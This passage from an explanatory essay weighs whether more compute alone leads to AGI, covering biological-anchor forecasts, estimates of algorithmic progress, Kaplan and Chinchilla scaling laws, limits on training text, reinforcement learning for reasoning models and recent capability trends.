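Alexander adds that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 when its inputs match actual growth, which agrees with much current opinion. That agreement is weak confirmation, since many people formed their opinion by watching the same trends. He also writes that Cotra's original date no longer seems plausible. In 2026, however, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts still gave a median date of 2050, though for a more demanding definition of AGI. Cotra was wrong about the growth of effective compute, but it is too early to judge her date.

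### How much progress comes from better algorithms

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely, partly because researchers measure different things. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) compared language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pretraining compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* gives the same rate for the cost of developing a model, and attributes the decline to better data as well as better training techniques. In 2025, Dario Amodei guessed that the rate was about fourfold a year.

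By far the highest estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the dangers of AI. It puts progress between 2023 and 2025 at 16 to 60 times a year. But this is "catch-up" progress, or how much less compute developers need to match a level that somebody has already reached, and it includes post-training. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy objected that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had made up for inefficient methods with a great deal of compute, so almost any later model looks efficient by comparison.

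Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, that even threefold is misleading. He thinks improvements to the learning algorithm, apart from the transformer, have cut the computing needed for training by less than a factor of ten since 2018. That is about 30% a year, the rate Cotra assumed. He tested his view on nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 but costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. He guesses that this 600-fold saving combines a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from tuning the software to the hardware and 8 from better data. Byrnes says he has no experience training language models, and his split is rough. If it is approximately right, though, much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data.

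Byrnes relies on experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025). Earlier work had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues measured individual improvements in small models and added estimates from other studies, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain. Much of the rest came from the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, whose advantage grows with scale. Suppose a transformer is 10 times as efficient as an LSTM in a small training run and 100 times as efficient in a large one. A developer who switches designs once and then only adds compute will appear to make another tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency without changing the algorithm again.

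This makes the 54% share for compute uncertain. If algorithms improve by only 30% a year independently of scale, the share rises to 83%, but if they improve 16-fold a year, it falls to about a third. A defender of the strict claim can reasonably count the gains from scaling up an unchanged transformer as gains from compute, but someone had to invent the transformer first, and the same compute would have achieved much less with LSTMs.

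Compute also helps researchers find better methods. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a team from the University of Chicago's XLab reports that the largest algorithmic advances took a lot of compute to develop and test, and that researchers could not simply scale them up from small versions. The forecasting model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) makes algorithmic progress depend on the compute available for experiments, so a slowdown in chips would also slow algorithmic progress. The paper acknowledges that this assumption is disputable. If it is correct, it supports the broad claim, because more compute would lead to some of the improvements in method.

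### Twenty watts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, rejected the approach in a 2021 essay subtitled "The Trick That Never Works". He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year when engineers can supply 20 watts to a computer. Brains and computers use energy in different ways, so we can infer little about one's consumption from the other's. He thought the same was true of computation, because researchers might need far less compute than the brain uses or far more, depending on how well they understood intelligence.

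Moravec's failed prediction for 2010 supports Yudkowsky's objection, since hardware reached the brain's estimated power and human-level AI didn't follow. Cotra's approach is less vulnerable to it, because she included the computation needed for training and compared her estimates with real neural networks. But her central estimate still assumes that a brain-like amount of computation, organised like a neural network of 2020, would produce brain-like results.

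Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, replied in the Cold Takes post *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that Cotra's method is useful for setting limits on the date. If training a huge network would eventually work, AGI should arrive by the time somebody can afford to do it, or earlier if somebody finds a cheaper way. This answers the objection that a better method might need less compute, but not the objection that the known method might never work, since then being able to afford the training run would set no limit on the date.

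On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives a more empirical reply. Yudkowsky expected some new approach to make Cotra's calculations irrelevant, and in Alexander's view none had by early 2026. Alexander noticed a change in the trend around 2024, when reasoning models appeared, but considered it too small to be the kind of break Yudkowsky meant, a judgment other people would dispute. He credits Yudkowsky with arguing that AGI would come before 2050 because people would keep looking for better methods, although nobody yet knows whether it will arrive by then.

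The blogger nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's report was mostly a complicated way of assuming Moore's law, the historical trend towards cheaper and more powerful chips. If compute keeps getting cheaper for long enough, developers will have enough for almost any method, even one as absurd as repeating evolution. Alexander replied that every forecast has background assumptions, and that Cotra's model is still useful for calculating a date if Moore's law holds. He also thinks AGI will probably arrive before Moore's law breaks down.

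So far, spending has mattered more than Moore's law. According to *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, companies' spending has grown about 2.5 times a year, while hardware has become only 35% to 60% more cost-effective a year. It forecasts that this spending growth will become very hard to sustain after about 2030, when each new generation would need data centres costing hundreds of billions of dollars. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, cheaper chips will matter much more, and so will nostalgebraist's objection. Growth may already be under some pressure, because Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that total compute capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, and training runs can grow faster than that only by taking a larger share of the chips.

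Nostalgebraist also noticed that Cotra had based her forecast for algorithmic progress on one paper. Alexander concedes that this was the more important criticism, because a model with many parts can still depend almost entirely on one or two of them. Marius Hobbhahn, another AI researcher, similarly complained that Cotra had used single values instead of ranges for some of the most important rates. Her model therefore gave less than a 10% chance to dates that many forecasters now consider the most likely.

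### Where the model assumes that compute is enough

Cotra said on AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) that she used the year when developers could afford the training compute as a proxy for the year when transformative AI would arrive. The proxy works only if that compute is enough. The model represents this assumption as a 90% probability that a training run using no more compute than all of evolution would succeed with the methods of 2020, provided that developers also had the necessary data and training environments. In the remaining 10% of cases, such a run would not succeed, and the model forecasts no transformative AI this century. If the 90% were changed to zero, the same calculations would forecast no AGI, however fast compute grew.

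Cotra based her 90% partly on the fact that neural networks had learned to recognise objects and control movement with far less compute than evolution took to produce those abilities. She estimated that training AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, took less compute than one second of evolution. She also thought experts had little basis for confidence that such an enormous training run would fail. This resembles the argument Dreyfus mocked, that nobody had proved machine intelligence impossible, but Cotra had much better evidence that her method could learn difficult things. She acknowledged that training might get stuck in a poor solution, whatever its scale. Her reasons support the judgement that compute would be enough, but the model contains no test of it.

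Larger training runs partly test the assumption. If algorithmic progress was threefold a year, Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with the methods of 2020. That is more than the lifetime anchor's median of 10²⁸, and AI has not yet transformed the world as the Industrial Revolution did, so the lifetime anchor was probably too low. If this effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, the largest training runs will reach the short-horizon median of 10³¹ in about 2027. Failures at the lower anchors can make the assumption less plausible but cannot refute it, because a forecaster can move to a higher anchor, and no one will reach the evolution figure for a very long time.

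Alexander thinks the short-horizon anchor is already too low, because AI systems can complete tasks that take people hours and still aren't AGI. He takes the task lengths from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task a model can complete. However, Cotra's horizon is the time it takes to get feedback *during training*. Language models learned mostly by predicting the next word, where the feedback is immediate, and they can now complete those hours-long tasks. This favours the short-horizon anchor, since it suggests that a model can learn to do long tasks from mostly quick feedback.

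### Unlimited compute: AIXI and simulated evolution

A mathematical argument that doesn't depend on the brain supports the limit claim. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined AIXI, an ideal agent that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. It considers every computer program that could have produced everything it has observed. It gives a program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler explanations count for more. It uses the weighted programs to predict the results of every possible plan, and takes the first action of the plan with the highest expected total reward.

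Suppose only two programs fit AIXI's observations, one 10 bits long and the other 13. The shorter program gets 2³ = 8 times the weight, so their probabilities are 8/9 and 1/9. If the shorter program predicts a reward of 1 for pressing a button and the longer one predicts −10, the expected reward is 8/9 − 10/9 = −2/9. AIXI won't press the button if doing nothing brings 0.

No computer can run AIXI exactly, because no general procedure can determine which programs will ever finish. Hutter therefore defined a version, AIXItl, that considers only programs up to a chosen length l and lets each run for a chosen time t. It does at least as well as any program within those limits that can prove its own estimates of reward are not too high. Each decision takes about t × 2ˡ steps. For a limit of 1,000 bits, 2ˡ is about 10³⁰¹, which is as impractical as generating every program of that length. In 2011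 Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues built a much rougher approximation that ordinary computers could run. It learned noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker and a small version of Pac-Man.

AIXItl supports the limit claim well, because people already know the procedure and mainly lack the compute. But compute would not provide the rewards, which somebody has to choose, or the observations the agent learns from. AIXI is also intelligent in the mathematical sense only relative to the programming language in which it measures a program's length, because the weights depend on that language. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that with a badly chosen language, AIXI can assign such a high probability to disaster after any unfamiliar action that it never tries one.

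A computer with unlimited power could simulate evolution on a planet until natural selection produced intelligence again, given suitable starting conditions. Carl Shulman and Bostrom pointed out in 2012 that we don't know how often evolution produces intelligence. Anyone asking the question must live on a planet where it did, so intelligence on Earth might still have been an extraordinary piece of luck. With unlimited compute, the simulation could be repeated until intelligence evolved, but any finite estimate of the compute needed, if based on Earth's history, could be far too low.

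Cotra's 10⁴¹ FLOP also leaves out most of what such a simulation would need, because she counted only the animals' nervous systems. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* points out that the environment must be simulated too, and that a world in which animals can evolve takes much more compute than a video game. Even without the environment, 10⁴¹ FLOP on today's chips would use more energy than the world now consumes in 100 million years. Anyone who wanted to repeat evolution would first have to find a new, far more efficient method.

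## Scaling laws and the scaling hypothesis

Cotra had to assume that a big enough training run would work, but researchers can directly measure one effect of extra compute, the steady fall in prediction error that scaling laws describe.

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over a large amount of text. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 1/10 gives 2.30, so a lower loss means better prediction.

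### Kaplan's experiments

For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the datasets from 22 million to 23 billion tokens.

Loss followed a power law in each of model size, data and compute, as long as the other two were not limiting the model. This means that multiplying one of them by a fixed factor multiplied the loss by a fixed factor. Doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95, and ten times the compute multiplied it by about 0.89. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The shape of the network hardly mattered by comparison, since a model with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48. These results bear directly on the strict claim because the basic method stayed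 the same.

Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide a given amount of compute between model size and training data. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, so the same compute can train either a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. They concluded that most of any extra compute should go into size, and that with ten times the compute, a developer should make the model more than five times as large but use less than twice as much text.

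### Chinchilla and the cause of the disagreement

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind reached a different answer in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on up to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split of compute between model size and data in three ways: varying the length of training for each model size, varying the model size for each of nine compute budgets, and fitting a formula to all the results. In all three estimates, model size and data had to grow about equally. With ten times the compute, the model should therefore be about three times as large and trained on about three times as much text.

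They tested this on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, which by their estimate was about four times too large for its compute. Their new model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%. A little of the gain may have come from a better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters. The two models used about the same compute, so compute alone doesn't determine how good a model is.

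Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the disagreement on the learning rate, which developers usually lower as training goes on. Kaplan and colleagues had used a schedule meant for very long runs, so in shorter runs the rate had hardly come down. This turned out to explain little. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, analysed over 900 training runs and began by reproducing the older result, in which the best model size grew as compute to the power 0.84. (Kaplan and colleagues' raw figure was 0.88, which they had adjusted to 0.73.) Then they corrected one thing at a time:

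- Counting the compute in the network's last layer, which Kaplan and colleagues had left out, lowered the exponent to 0.71.
- Shortening the warm-up, a gentle start to training that had lasted too long for small models, lowered it to 0.60.
- Matching the learning-rate schedule to each run lowered it only to 0.57.
- Tuning the optimiser for each model size, with no lowering of the learning rate at all, gave 0.50, in line with Chinchilla.

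Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found a similar cause by working in the opposite direction. They started from Chinchilla's formula and calculated what Kaplan and colleagues would have seen if it were true. Kaplan's study had ignored the embeddings, the table of numbers that represents each token in the vocabulary, whose share of the model shrinks from large to negligible as models grow. When Pearce and Song left this table out and looked only at small models, they got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73.

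Errors that mattered only in small models had led to bad advice about large ones. GPT-3, Gopher and the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG all trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, while Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model of GPT-3's size should have had 3.7 trillion. Although the trend in loss had been smooth over many orders of magnitude, developers who relied on it wasted a great deal of compute.

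### The formula

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this equation to their results:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that an ideal predictor would still have, because nobody can know for certain how a text will continue. They estimated it at 1.69.
- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from having a model of limited size, with A = 406.4 and α = 0.34.
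- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from training on a limited amount of text, with B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

For Chinchilla, 70 billion to the power 0.34 is about 4,870, and 406.4 divided by that is 0.083. 1.4 trillion to the power 0.28 is about 2,520, which makes the last term 0.163. Adding 1.69 gives a loss of 1.94. The table compares this with Gopher and with a model that has ten times Chinchilla's size and training text, and so uses a hundred times the compute.

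| Model | Parameters | Tokens | E | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.69 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Ten times both | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.69 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |

A hundred times as much compute therefore lowers the loss from 1.94 to 1.81, which halves the part of the loss that developers can reduce. The typical probability that the model assigns to the right token rises only from 14.4% to 16.3%, but the maximum under this formula is 18.5%.

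The formula also shows why data must grow along with compute. If a developer kept Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens and made the model infinitely large, the size term would disappear but the data term would stay at 0.163. The loss would be 1.85, worse than that of the 700-billion-parameter model trained on more text. The formula assumes a single pass through the text, and repeating it several times would help somewhat. Even so, if the strict claim means adding compute without new data, these results are evidence against it.

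The constants are less certain than they look. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a graph in the original paper and found that the published formula fitted them badly. Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting software had stopped too early, and they had rounded β enough to distort the results. The new constants put E, the lowest loss any model could reach, at 1.82, and change the result of the worked example from 1.97 to 1.89. The old formula's prediction for the larger model, 1.81, is slightly below that minimum. The advice to increase size and data together still held. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) examined a problem with the parameter counts by redoing the fit under three interpretations of how large the original models had been, and the advice held there too.

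### Beyond the measured range

The 700-billion-parameter model in the example is more than forty times the size of the largest model in the fit. Such extrapolations can work very well. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute.

Kaplan and colleagues knew that their trends could not continue forever, since loss can't fall below the unpredictability of the text. They calculated that their formulas would contradict each other at very roughly a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, where the trend for compute would start to predict a lower loss than the trend for data allowed. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed a slight bend in their results at high compute and left it out of the formula. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) acknowledges that nobody has a settled explanation of why loss follows a power law. Without one,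 there is no theory from which to work out how far the trend should extend.

### From lower loss to intelligence

Even a perfect forecast of a model's loss would not be enough to predict what the model can do. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher and beat it in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects, some by a wide margin, but did worse in four, including formal logic and college mathematics.

Abilities can also appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly. Suppose a task has ten steps and a mistake in any of them ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes about 11% of such tasks, and one that gets each step right 95% of the time completes about 60%. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many apparent jumps in ability come from all-or-nothing scoring like this. That makes the jumps less mysterious, but forecasting an ability still requires knowing how it depends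 on the loss.

In *Will scaling work?* (2023), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel presented the dispute as a debate between an imaginary Believer and Skeptic. The Skeptic complains that MMLU tests memory, with questions such as who was president when Bill Clinton was born, and that models fail at longer work. The Skeptic's example is SWE-bench, a test made from real software problems, of which Claude 2 solved only 4.8%. Leading models passed 70% on a cleaned-up version in 2025, although OpenAI later found that models had seen some of the problems in training. Training methods had also changed, so the improvement supports the broad claim more than the strict one.

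The best-known argument that falling loss leads to intelligence is in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay that the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen wrote after OpenAI announced GPT-3. A model first learns easy regularities, such as which letters are common, which words exist and which occur together. After that, only harder errors are left. Guessing at random between "he" and "she" adds less than 0.02 bits per character to a model's average loss, and forgetting whether somebody in a story is dead adds far less. To remove such errors, a model has to keep track of what the text is about. For example, it can memorise a few sums, but the internet contains too many, so learning arithmetic eventually becomes the most efficient way to predict the answers.

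Gwern estimated that humans predict text with a loss of about 0.7 bits per character. He asked how anyone could say that a model didn't understand if it could predict every text as well as a person.

By a rough calculation, Chinchilla reached that level in 2022. Its loss of 1.94 nats per token equals 2.8 bits per token, or 0.7 bits per character at about four characters per token. The human estimate came from different texts, so the match may be partly luck. But Buck Shlegeris and colleagues tested people directly the same year and found them worse at predicting the next token than even fairly small language models. Chinchilla was still not an AGI, and it scored more than twenty points below human experts on MMLU.

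This is probably because loss is an average. A model can match a person's average by knowing far more names, dates and stock phrases than any person does, while still making mistakes in reasoning that the person would not. Gwern had listed this among his reasons for doubt, along with the possibility that the method would need more text than exists. He also required the model to do as well as a person on *every* text, which is much harder than matching an average. So the argument may still be right about an ideal predictor, but human-level loss is not the sign of human-level intelligence that it seemed to be in 2020.

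Gwern uses the term "strong scaling hypothesis" for the idea that once researchers have a design that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge. This is close to the strict claim, except that it also requires large and varied data. The future systems he described included video, robotics and planning, so his forecast is a version of the broad claim. He contrasts the strong hypothesis with a weak one, which he attributes to DeepMind. On that view, compute matters a great deal, but researchers must still invent the parts of a mind one by one before they can scale them up.

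### Amodei's ingredients

Dario Amodei, who guided Kaplan's project at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, defends the broad claim. He has said that his 2017 document, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", listed the few things he thought mattered: raw compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that works at any scale, and some techniques for keeping the arithmetic stable. He thought clever new methods mattered much less.

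Amodei has also compared scaling to a chemical reaction that stops when one of the ingredients runs out. Chinchilla's formula supports this comparison, since either term can keep the loss high on its own. The part of his list about objectives is harder to test. He counts both next-word prediction and reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and receives rewards for success, as objectives that scale. A developer can therefore switch from one to the other without contradicting him, although a critic could fairly call that a new method.

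### Sutton's bitter lesson, and his case against language models

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, made a more general argument a year before Kaplan's paper. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) says that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of computation had proved the most effective "by a large margin". Programs with built-in expert knowledge may do better for a few years, but as compute gets cheaper, methods that can use more of it overtake them. This had happened in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The methods that won were search and learning, and Sutton advised researchers to build in only those and let the system discover the rest.

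Rodney Brooks replied within a week that human knowledge had only moved to a different place. The designers of image-recognition networks, for example, had built in the fact that an object is the same object wherever it appears in the picture.

Sutton's lesson implies none of the three claims about AGI, because it only compares methods with one another. A general method could beat every rival and still fall short of general intelligence. The lesson supports the broad claim most, since it suggests that further progress will come from general methods and cheaper compute, but it doesn't imply that the right general method already exists.

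Many people nevertheless took the essay as a defence of language models. In a September 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton disagreed. He argued that language models learn what a person would say, not what results from their own actions. He thinks intelligence requires a goal in the world, and he doesn't count predicting the next token as one. A model in use also doesn't learn from what happens next, whereas an animal does so all its life. He accepted that these models use enormous amounts of compute, but they also depend on enormous amounts of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models.

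Patel suggested that developers could start with human text and add learning from experience later. Sutton said this was possible in principle, but that in earlier cases researchers who began with human knowledge had failed to move beyond it.

AlphaZero is good evidence for Sutton's view, because it became superhuman at chess and Go without studying any human games. However, a program can play millions of games against itself in a short time, and the rules determine who has won. No system trained only on its own experience yet has anything like a language model's general knowledge. If Sutton is right, the strict claim is false, because developers are now scaling language models.

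### How much text there is

The most concrete objection to scaling is that developers will run out of training text. Patel's Skeptic estimates that an AI able to write a scientific paper would need 10³⁵ FLOP of training, about the middle of Cotra's range, and 100,000 times more data than developers seemed to have.

We can check this with Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. Since training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens, a run of 10³⁵ FLOP would use about 5.8 × 10¹⁷ tokens. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the stock of usable public text written by people is about 300 trillion tokens, give or take a factor of three. The run would therefore need about 1,900 times the available text, a much smaller gap than the Skeptic claims but still far too large to close by searching for more text.

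The limit would arrive well before 10³⁵ FLOP. The full stock of 300 trillion tokens would be enough to train a model of 15 trillion parameters with about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, roughly 50 times Grok 4's training compute. If compute kept growing fivefold a year and all of it went into pretraining, a single run would need the whole stock by about the start of 2028. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text up to four times is almost as good as having new text, but that further repetition soon adds little. Four passes would allow sixteen times the compute, and growth at that rate would use that up in less than two more years.

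Developers also train models on more text than Chinchilla's ratio requires. A small model costs less to run, so it can be worth training one on much more text than would give the best performance for the training budget. In 2024, Meta trained the smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter.

But predictions of an immediate shortage were wrong. The Skeptic expected high-quality text to run out in 2024. In 2025, the Chinese company Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, about 25 times as many as Chinchilla used. Some of these tokens came from documents that another model had converted into text, and some were synthetic, or written by a model.

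### Making more data

Amodei told Patel in 2023 that a lack of data would probably not block scaling, because there are many sources of data and many ways to generate more, but he declined to give details. At the time, Patel thought scaling would fail if synthetic data did not work. He gave a 70% probability that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would produce AGI by 2040.

In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that when models train on the output of earlier models, generation after generation, rare material disappears and quality collapses. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that this doesn't happen if developers keep the original human text and add the synthetic text to it. Synthetic text can also work better than repeating the same text. While developing its Kimi K2 model in 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI compared training ten times on the same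 passages with training once on each of ten rewritten versions. Accuracy on a test of factual questions was 23.8% with repetition and 28.9% with rewriting. Rewriting helps a model learn what is already in the text, but it can't add facts that nobody has written down.

Reinforcement learning might do more, because a system can find answers that are not in its training data. The Believer in Patel's debate says that if a model solves a hard problem once in a hundred attempts, developers can reward that attempt, and after more training the model may succeed ten times in a hundred and then ninety. The Skeptic replies that nobody has shown that this adds new abilities rather than bringing out existing ones.

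In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported a result that matched the first half of what the Believer expected. It trained a model called R1-Zero by rewarding correct answers, without first giving it worked solutions to imitate, and the model's score on an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The evidence on the Skeptic's question is mixed. Later that year, Yang Yue and colleagues found that the original models, given enough attempts, could solve at least as many problems as the versions trained with reinforcement learning, which suggests that the training mostly made good answers more frequent. But researchers at Nvidia reported that much longer training let a model solve some problems on which the original had failed at every attempt.

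Both results come from tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer in seconds and developers can produce new problems almost without limit. More compute does little to speed up results that are slow to arrive, as in Mukunda's example of curing cancer.

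## From GPT-4.5 to reasoning models: progress after pretraining gains slowed

Developers turned to reinforcement learning in earnest in 2024, when larger pretraining runs seemed to bring smaller gains. That November, The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's next big model, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Both articles relied on unnamed sources, and Sam Altman replied on social media that there was "no wall". But Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI that year, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had levelled off.

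OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who had tried it early, put its pretraining compute at about ten times GPT-4's. Developers paid $75 per million tokens of input, 30 times the price of OpenAI's standard model, GPT-4o, and within two months OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from them. OpenAI's own scores from the launch compare it with GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a small "reasoning" model that had come out a month earlier:

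| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| Real software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, so the extra pretraining had helped. It also answered factual questions far more accurately than o3-mini, but o3-mini was much better at mathematics and programming and far cheaper to run. The scaling formula did not predict a much larger gain from a tenfold increase in compute, since each such increase lowers loss by less than the one before, but developers now had a better use for the compute.

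### How a reasoning model uses compute

A reasoning model writes out a long series of steps before answering. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1-preview, in September 2024, two months before the reports about Orion. The full o1 solved 74% of the AIME problems with one attempt at each. When it made 64 attempts per problem and gave its most common answer, it solved 83%.

Writing out its reasoning helps a language model because the model does a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic for each token, about two FLOP per parameter. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore uses about 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP to produce the next token, whether the question is easy or hard. If it writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before answering, it can use 10,000 times as much computation. It can also write down intermediate results, detect a mistake and start again.

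Models learn to do this through reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. In DeepSeek's method for R1-Zero, for example, the model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and each one scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The training program subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation. If 4 answers out of 16 are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the tokens in the right answers a little more likely and those in the wrong answers a little less likely.

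R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training without anyone specifying a length, because longer answers were right more often. But if all 16 answers to a problem are wrong, their scores all equal the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore works only on a model that already succeeds sometimes, and so far developers have relied on pretraining to produce one. Transformer likewise says that most of what these models know still comes from pretraining on human data, and that reinforcement learning refines how they reason with it.

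GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was clearly better than GPT-4.5, even though Epoch AI estimates that it took less compute to train.

### Ord's exchange rates

In October 2025, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, worked out how much the new kinds of compute were improving performance. He started from two graphs that OpenAI had published with o1. One plotted the AIME score against compute for reinforcement learning and the other against compute for inference, each over a roughly hundredfold increase.

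Increasing inference compute a hundredfold raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord treated the second gain as half the first, so going from 20% to 80% would take 100 × 100, or 10,000, times as much reinforcement learning. (His figures imply about 4,000, but he was reading them off graphs without numbers on the horizontal axis.) OpenAI's data for o3, the successor to o1, fit his rule fairly well, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning increased 10,000-fold.

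He then compared both with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the last. By earlier estimates, matching such a step takes about 1,000 times as much inference compute. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, its compute would have to grow a millionfold.

Much of this inefficiency comes from how little the model learns from each attempt. A 10,000-token solution is graded only as right or wrong, which gives the model at most one bit of information. In pretraining, the model gets a correction at every token of a text that long.

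Increasing reinforcement learning nevertheless added little to the cost of training at first, because developers had been using so little of it. Ord suggested, as an illustration, that o1 might have cost 1% more to train than the model it was built on, and o3 10% more. This advantage ends once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, which xAI's launch presentation suggested was the case for Grok 4 in July 2025. After that, using ten times as much reinforcement learning makes the whole training run 5.5 times as expensive. Ord calculated that another millionfold increase would use five years of the world's electricity.

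Scaling inference has a different drawback, because a company pays for long answers every time somebody asks a question but pays for pretraining only once. In Ord's example, most of the reasoning model's gain came from making its answers about 30 times as long. Ord concluded that developers may have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence, rather than just giving the same intelligence more time.

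His slopes come from one company's models and mostly from one mathematics competition, so they may not hold for other models or tasks. The same month, Devvrit Khatri and colleagues published a study of reinforcement learning that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Performance followed an S-curve as compute increased, and different training recipes levelled off at different heights. With their best recipe, they could predict the result of a 100,000 GPU-hour run from its early part. More compute with a poor recipe will not reach the level of a good one, which weakens the strict claim.

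Long answers also get cheaper. *When will language models be good enough?* (Raffel, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a thirtyfold increase in cost would be offset in a little over three years. But Colin Raffel, a computer scientist, doubts that developers should keep scaling. Airliners got faster every year until the 1960s, and many people expected supersonic travel to follow, but the extra speed turned out not to be worth the expense and noise. Language models could likewise stop growing while scaling still works, because fewer and fewer customers are willing to pay for it.

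### Progress since 2024

If the end of easy pretraining gains had slowed AI progress, the slowdown should appear in the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks to jointly estimate how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is. This puts models on one scale even if they have no benchmarks in common. The units are arbitrary, so a score is meaningful only relative to other models' scores.

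GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Scores rose by about 9 points a year from GPT-4 to o1 and about 16 from GPT-5 to Astra. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024 and finds that the best score rose about 90% faster afterwards. That date is a few months too early for o1 to have caused the acceleration, though nobody can date such a change to the exact month.

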